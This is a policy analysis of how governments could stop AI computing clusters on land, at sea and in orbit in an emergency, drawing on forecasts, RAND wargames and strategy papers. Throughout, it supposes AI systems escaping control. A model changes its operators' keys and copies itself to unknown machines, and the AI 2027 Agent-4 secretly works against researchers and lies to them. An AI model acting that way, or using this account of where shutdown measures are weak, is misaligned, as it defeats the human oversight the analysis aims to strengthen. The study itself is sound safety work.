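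Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* proposes to treat US-licensed satellites as US territory for data privacy and export control, with ground stations serving as customs checkpoints. This would strengthen the US government's claim to the satellites and leave other countries with authority mainly over the ground stations on their own land.

#### Licenses, ground stations and orders

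American law divides the supervision of private satellites among several agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and can refuse a payload that endangers national security, but only before the launch. The FCC licenses a satellite's radio, and other agencies handle matters such as imaging. Congress didn't set up any of these licenses to supervise what a satellite computes.

Suspending Starmind's FCC license would be an awkward way to stop it. The satellites will send their data by laser, and the FCC has limited their radio to backup and emergency commands. Without the license, the computing could continue over the lasers, but SpaceX would lose its backup means of controlling the satellites. The president's emergency power under section 606 of the Communications Act is much better suited to a ground antenna than to a server. But SpaceX plans to send Starmind's results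 down through Starlink, its internet service, so closing Starlink's ground stations would also cut off Starlink's ordinary customers.

An order to SpaceX would be more precise, because the company could shut down only the computers and keep control of the spacecraft. SpaceX will also build the satellites, launch them and carry their data, so one order could stop everything. But if SpaceX refused, officials would have no independent company like Oracle to turn to. They would have to go to court or find a law that let them take over the control rooms.

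#### A halt in orbit

Now suppose Dunmore owns 500 satellites of SpaceX's design, registered in the United States, and sends their data through Starlink. Together the satellites would average 60 megawatts of power, about a twentieth of Colossus 2's. Suppose also that Larch loses control of a model it is serving from these satellites.

Officials would order Larch to withdraw the model and Dunmore to turn off the computers, which its control center could do through the laser links. If Dunmore refused, SpaceX could stop carrying its traffic while the government asked a judge for a restraining order. Marshals could then go to the control center, an ordinary building on land, but they would need somebody who knew the commands and had the keys.

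The situation would be much worse if the model had changed the keys. There is no breaker or gas valve to shut off, and sunlight would keep powering the chips. Disconnecting the satellites from Starlink would contain the model only if no other ground station or satellite communicated with them. Shooting down even one satellite would scatter debris through orbits that other satellites use, and the debris from shooting down 500 would be a catastrophe in itself.

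A cheap precaution would be a timer, built into the power supply and separate from the computers, that shuts them off unless it receives a signed message from the ground every day. Regulators would have to require the timer before launch, since nobody could install it afterwards.

### Does leaving land mean leaving the law?

Radio stations have also tried to escape government control by operating at sea. In August 1967 Britain made it a crime for its citizens to staff, supply or advertise on the pirate radio ships anchored off its coast. Most of the stations closed at once. Radio Caroline lasted until March 1968, when the Dutch company that supplied its two ships towed them to Amsterdam over unpaid bills. The station later returned to sea and was still broadcasting in 1989, when Dutch officials boarded its ship and took the transmitters.

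A company called HavenCo tried the same thing with servers in 2000. It rented space on Sealand, a wartime gun platform off the English coast whose occupants claim it is an independent country. Britain had extended its territorial sea past the platform in 1987. HavenCo never found many customers and closed in 2008.

An AI cluster at sea or in orbit would depend on land even more than an offshore radio station does. Like a cluster in a foreign country, it would need export licenses for American chips and a steady supply of spare parts. Technicians can reach a ship by boat to replace failed chips, but they can't do this for a cluster in orbit.

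Satellites also wear out. Starcloud's *Satellite Space Station Authorizations* (2026) gives an expected lifetime of five years, so maintaining 88,000 satellites would require about 340 new ones a week. Starcloud hopes to build 100 a week, enough to sustain 26,000. A government that controlled the launch sites could shut down such a network by refusing to launch replacements, but this would take years and be no use in an emergency.

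The owners, engineers, customers and, usually, bank accounts are on land too. A company can still choose which government it answers to by registering its ship or satellite in a lenient country. That country may respond slowly to a foreign request, and if people lost control of an AI system, a delay of a few days could matter more than who has legal authority.

States are building some offshore computing themselves, which is another, simpler reason it does not escape state control. A state-owned company helped build the Shanghai site. China's satellites are under the Chinese government's authority, and at least one of its other space-computing networks, Tiansuan, relies on ground stations in several Chinese regions, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled*. Washington could not order those satellites, or the much larger clusters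 in Inner Mongolia, to stop.

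## Crisis scenarios and exercises

No government is publicly known to have halted a frontier training run in an emergency. Officials preparing for such an emergency can consult forecasts, crisis games and strategy papers. Forecasts can be checked against later events, but strategy papers have to be judged on their reasoning. A game records what its players wanted and where they got stuck, but it can't show that their plan would have worked. Most of these sources cover what an AI system might do in more detail than who owns the data centers it runs in, so their assumptions about the computing clusters should be checked.

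### Moving the chips to one company

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month to two different endings. The writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the published text is their own best guess, not a record of any game. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. They consider their forecast much better grounded through 2026 than after it.

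In August 2027 of the scenario, the White House plans to use the Defense Production Act to take the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 percent to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. In one ending, the president carries out a version of the plan that November, shutting down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and selling most of their computing to OpenBrain.

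The real Defense Production Act wouldn't support this, because Congress let its power to take property end in 1953. Officials might get a similar result by ordering chip owners to put OpenBrain's work first, but that would partly be a way to shut down other companies' projects, and no court has settled whether the Act allows that. *AI 2027* concedes in a note that the step depends on the cooperation of the companies' leaders, who accept nominal payments and places in the merged organization and don't sue. The president would barely need the Act with that much cooperation, and would face five companies in court without it.

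He would also need the cooperation of the companies that own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so an order to take Anthropic's data centers would have to go to Amazon, Google and its other suppliers. In one way this makes the plan easier, because a chip owner can switch chips from one customer to another without moving any hardware.

Gathering half the world's AI computing would be harder. The scenario reaches that figure by putting the American share at 70 percent and excluding 20 points of that as too scattered or too important to other users. But all the sites that Epoch AI tracks, including those in China, hold only about 46 percent of the world's total by its central estimate, so OpenBrain would fall short even if it took over every one of them.

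The scenario's halt follows a committee vote, does not involve the Act, and leaves the clusters running throughout. By October 2027 researchers suspect that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government representatives, which exists only because the government wrote it into a contract with OpenBrain, must decide whether to keep using the model. The scenario has two endings, each following a six-to-four vote. If the committee votes to continue, AI eventually kills almost everyone. If it votes to slow down, staff first lock the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. They then question isolated copies about their research and catch them in contradictory lies before shutting the model down and returning to an older one.

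This suggests that the best halt may be a narrow one that preserves the evidence. It also assumes that the company accepts government representatives and follows the committee's decisions. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 shows that a real developer might not sign such a contract. In the story, officials and OpenBrain also agree on a system for emergency shutdown of any data center where something suspicious is found, but neither ending depends on whether it works.

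### Attacking a rival country's clusters

*AI 2027* predicted that China would concentrate its computing at one site. In its scenario for mid-2026, the Chinese government begins to nationalize AI research and builds a huge data center for DeepCent at the coastal Tianwan nuclear power plant. The site already has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world, and by February 2027 it holds 2 million H100-equivalents.

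This part of the forecast already looks too fast. In early December 2026 the largest known Chinese cluster, at Bayin Ulanqab, had about 123,000 H100-equivalents, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei still had separate sites. Public lists probably miss some Chinese clusters, but a two-gigawatt cluster's cooling equipment would be hard to hide from satellites.

The scenario's account of how to attack such a site is still useful. After Chinese spies steal an OpenBrain model, the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage because the Tianwan site has closed its outside connections. Later attacks, and China's precautions against them, slow its progress by 25 percent and eventually by 40 percent. By then, the most promising ways to attack the site are through its supply of new chips, its few workers, and its electricity. The Pentagon also draws up a plan to bomb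 Chinese data centers. One large site is easier to defend against hackers than many small ones, but it is also a single target for missiles. A missile aimed at Tianwan could also hit a nuclear reactor.

The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* bases a policy on such threats. Its authors are Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage should deter every state from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A rival would start with spying and covert tampering. It could then launch cyberattacks on a cluster's power or cooling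 and, as a last resort, bomb the data center.

The paper advises states to build large AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Companies choose sites mainly for land and electricity, and some of the largest are in or near cities, including Colossus 2 in Memphis and Prometheus on the edge of Columbus, Ohio. Bombing either would endanger more people than bombing a site in the desert. A government that expected other states to act on the paper's reasoning would have a reason to object to another large data center near a city.

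Critics have attacked several of the paper's premises. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, replied that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is poor. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas sabotage would have to come first, against a project that hadn't yet harmed anyone, and the other side might not see it as limited.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the arrangement would last. It is stable only if each state can monitor the others' projects and reliably interfere with them. Security at the clusters would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the weights but weak enough for a rival government to get in. Almost everyone else is trying to improve security. RAND's report on preparing for a loss of control, by Somani and colleagues, urges governments to strengthen protection of model weights and training methods,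 which would also make their clusters harder to sabotage.

Satellite images can't show whether a cluster is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. If a company has spread a training run over several sites, destroying one of them might not end the run.

The threat may also be more dangerous to the United States than its supporters expect. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation of security at frontier AI projects, warns that American data centers depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components and that China could compromise many of them. If that is right, China could sabotage some American clusters without firing a missile or stealing a password. The United States has no obvious equivalent way to sabotage Chinese sites, though it can restrict the supply of advanced chips.

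### When the AI has already spread

Beginning in spring 2025, RAND ran four exercises in which people responded to a fictional AI system that was already out of anyone's control. Groups of 11 to 14 played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

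The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example against Taiwan. If an AI system had done it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought the United States could hardly do both at once. An official looking at a suspicious data center in Inner Mongolia might likewise have to choose between threatening Beijing and asking it for help before knowing what had happened.

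Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. No US law gives an official a general power to order this, and isolating a shared site could cut off a hospital or a bank. Players in all four games doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems on a wide scale, or even knew which ones were in use. They noted that officials would depend on the owners of affected networks for information, and that most people who understand AI models work for private companies.

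The games are good evidence that, in the first hours, experienced people would ask for a culprit, a list of systems and a plan. They are weak evidence about whether a shutdown would work, because nobody tried one and the players had no time to prepare. They also could not test a halt at the source, because the AI had already left whatever cluster it started in by the time the players met.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing now in resilience to limit what an AI system could attack. Many of RAND's players similarly thought that an effective response to agents that had spread so far might be nearly impossible, and they wanted backup systems and secure communications in place beforehand.

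In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice, if a rogue AI threatened humanity. The paper, written for RAND, is a technical analysis, not a wargame or a forecast. Vermeer considers three options that might work worldwide. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers. He also excludes missile strikes on computing and power sites because they would be hard to scale globally.

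One way to halt AI computing across a large area would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The strongest effect would cover only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Windowless metal siding reduces the field inside a building to about a tenth, and large data centers may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, but a cluster with its own gas plant could keep running through a blackout. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

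The second option is to shut down the internet, by interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses or by physically disconnecting key equipment. This could slow the AI's spread, but the internet has too many alternative routes to shut down completely, and the shutdown would cripple services that people need to respond. The third option is to release other AI programs to hunt the rogue one or crowd it out. Vermeer considers these programs speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

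He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation matters more than any of them. Acting in the hours before an AI system leaves its cluster is therefore much more valuable than acting in the days afterwards. Cutting power to one site at the grid breaker is a crude way to stop a system, but it is far better than setting off 150 nuclear explosions.

### An agreed halt with monitored clusters

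In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher compare the threat of sabotage with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of present trends. Their paper consists of an argument and about 400 research questions, and they rate the risks by their own judgment. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

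| Scenario | Who would control the clusters | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments that have agreed to limits | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies, with few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states or their companies | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

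The national project scenario comes partly from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also wanted the clusters built in the United States rather than in Middle Eastern dictatorships. So far the government is instead leasing federal land to private builders and discussing small stakes in developers, and it has approved the first chips for a cluster in Abu Dhabi. It could still meet his date, but it would have to change course quickly.

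Light-Touch is the scenario closest to the present. Barnett and Scher expected it to be unstable because governments would step in as AI became important to their armies and economies. Events in 2026 support this prediction. In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and in June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models.

Barnett and Scher favor the halt, though they admit that it would be difficult to set up, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. Governments would first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment to stop dangerous AI work whenever they chose. A worldwide halt could then last until researchers knew how to continue safely, possibly for decades.

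Political leaders may not act until AI has caused serious harm. Barnett and colleagues have a plan for that case, which they call the "Last-minute Wake-up". Governments would deal with the immediate emergency and then start monitoring the world's large clusters. Inspectors could require owners to switch the chips off, or allow approved work and check that nothing else was running. If dangerous models had already spread, governments would also have to restrict the running of existing models, and perhaps monitor ordinary computers.

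A second plan would stop the production of new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories can make them, and other countries could use satellite images and electricity data to check that a factory had closed. The plan is easier to agree on because it doesn't need inspectors inside anyone's data center. But it becomes less useful with every year of delay, because Colossus 2 and the other existing clusters would keep running. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing to grow tenfold in two years.

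Both plans would face the same obstacles as any other attempt to halt computing clusters. Inspectors can't monitor sites they don't know about, and many sites are missing from public lists. Governments could require chipmakers and owners to report those sites, but in the United States that would probably take a new law, as would a lasting order to switch off privately owned chips. China's government has broader powers at home, but it would still have to let foreigners verify what it had done, and a camera in the server room would reveal a good deal about its military work.

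### One emergency at four sites

None of these scenarios traces a halt order from the official who signs it to the machines it is supposed to stop. Suppose that at midnight in Washington, Larch reports that a model in training has copied itself to machines that Larch can't identify. The cluster might be at any of four places: Dunmore's private site in Nebraska, land it leases on an Army base, a locally owned campus in the United Arab Emirates, or Dunmore's Liberian-registered ship 300 nautical miles off California.

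If Larch's controls still work, it can end the run at all four sites within minutes, without a signed order. The table covers the case where the model has changed the passwords and the building's operator wants a written order before touching the machines. The delays, counted from the midnight report, are estimates, and the signers outside Nebraska are inferred from the law, because nobody is known to have issued such an order.

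| Site | First lawful order | Who signs it | Likely delay (estimate) | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private US site | Temporary restraining order telling Dunmore to shut off Larch's racks | A federal judge | 6 to 24 hours | The run, until Dunmore obeys; then other customers' work |
| US military base | Order closing the gate | The base commander | Under 1 hour | The whole run |
| US military base, if the lease has a halt clause | Order to stop specified computing | The official named in the lease | 2 to 6 hours | Other tenants' work and the base's backup power |
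| Gulf campus | Order to the site's owner and the utility to cut the power | An Emirati official | 2 to 12 hours | Anything on backup generators, if the owner doesn't cooperate |
| Ship | Order to the captain to cut power to the chips | Liberia's maritime authority | 3 to 24 hours | The run, until the captain obeys; then the ship's engines and radio |

In Nebraska, most of the delay would come from deciding what to ask the judge for. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route when a company won't act voluntarily, but the Justice Department would still need a legal claim. Copying a program onto other people's computers without permission is normally a crime, but the main federal computer-crime law punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at Larch meant the copying to happen. A judge facing an obvious danger might sign an order anyway. Drafting the papers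 in advance could probably save several hours.

If the AI Kill Switch Act were law, the secretary of homeland security might be able to sign an order before dawn, but Larch's lawyers could argue that the act doesn't cover a model with no customers. The order would go to Larch, which has lost its controls in this scenario, so officials might still need the judge's order to Dunmore.

The Army commander can act fastest but achieves the least. Closing the gate wouldn't stop the model, which can run without anyone entering the site, and it might keep out the technicians who could unplug it. A halt clause in the lease would solve this, as long as Dunmore's contract with Larch contained the same terms. Without a halt clause, the Army would have to go to the same judge as in Nebraska, since revoking the lease would take much longer.

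In Abu Dhabi it would already be 8 or 9 in the morning, so the officials who could cut the power would be awake while many of their American counterparts were asleep. They could act within the hour if they agreed, but persuading them might take longer, because they would want evidence and would be giving up computing that their own ministries might use. The US government could send Larch an export letter in the meantime. In June 2026, however, a shutdown took about nine hours from the first phone demand, even with a company whose controls worked. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, from the Brookings Institution, treats the severity of the security risks at foreign sites as an open research question. A joint drill with the host government would answer part of that question.

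The ship would be training a smaller model, using 20,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of what Colossus 2 has. An American company runs Liberia's ship registry from an office in Virginia, so US officials could reach someone there quickly. Getting a formal instruction to the captain could take much longer, because Liberia has probably never had to decide whether a computation endangers anyone. The satellite company could disconnect the ship sooner, which would stop further copies of the model from leaving but also prevent Larch's engineers from working on it. Boarding the ship would take most of a day and require Liberia's permission.

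The copies on the unknown machines would keep running at every site. Officials who focused on the cluster could spend the night stopping only the one copy whose location they knew.

The cluster holds the best clues to where the other copies went. Its network records may show which addresses received several terabytes of data that evening. A sudden power cut would erase whatever was only in the servers' memory, possibly including signs of how the model got out. Officials would do better to cut the outgoing network connections first, save the records, and then switch off the racks. If the model is still sending out copies and nobody can reach the network equipment, they should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence.

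The model's size would help with the search. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a full copy of a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them to run at a useful speed, and few homes or offices have that many. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing, so officials could start by asking them about new rentals and unexplained activity since the evening before. But a compressed copy could run on fewer chips, and a foreign company might not answer. A dormant copy would be even harder to find, because it needs only a disk and might not appear in anyone's records until it started running.
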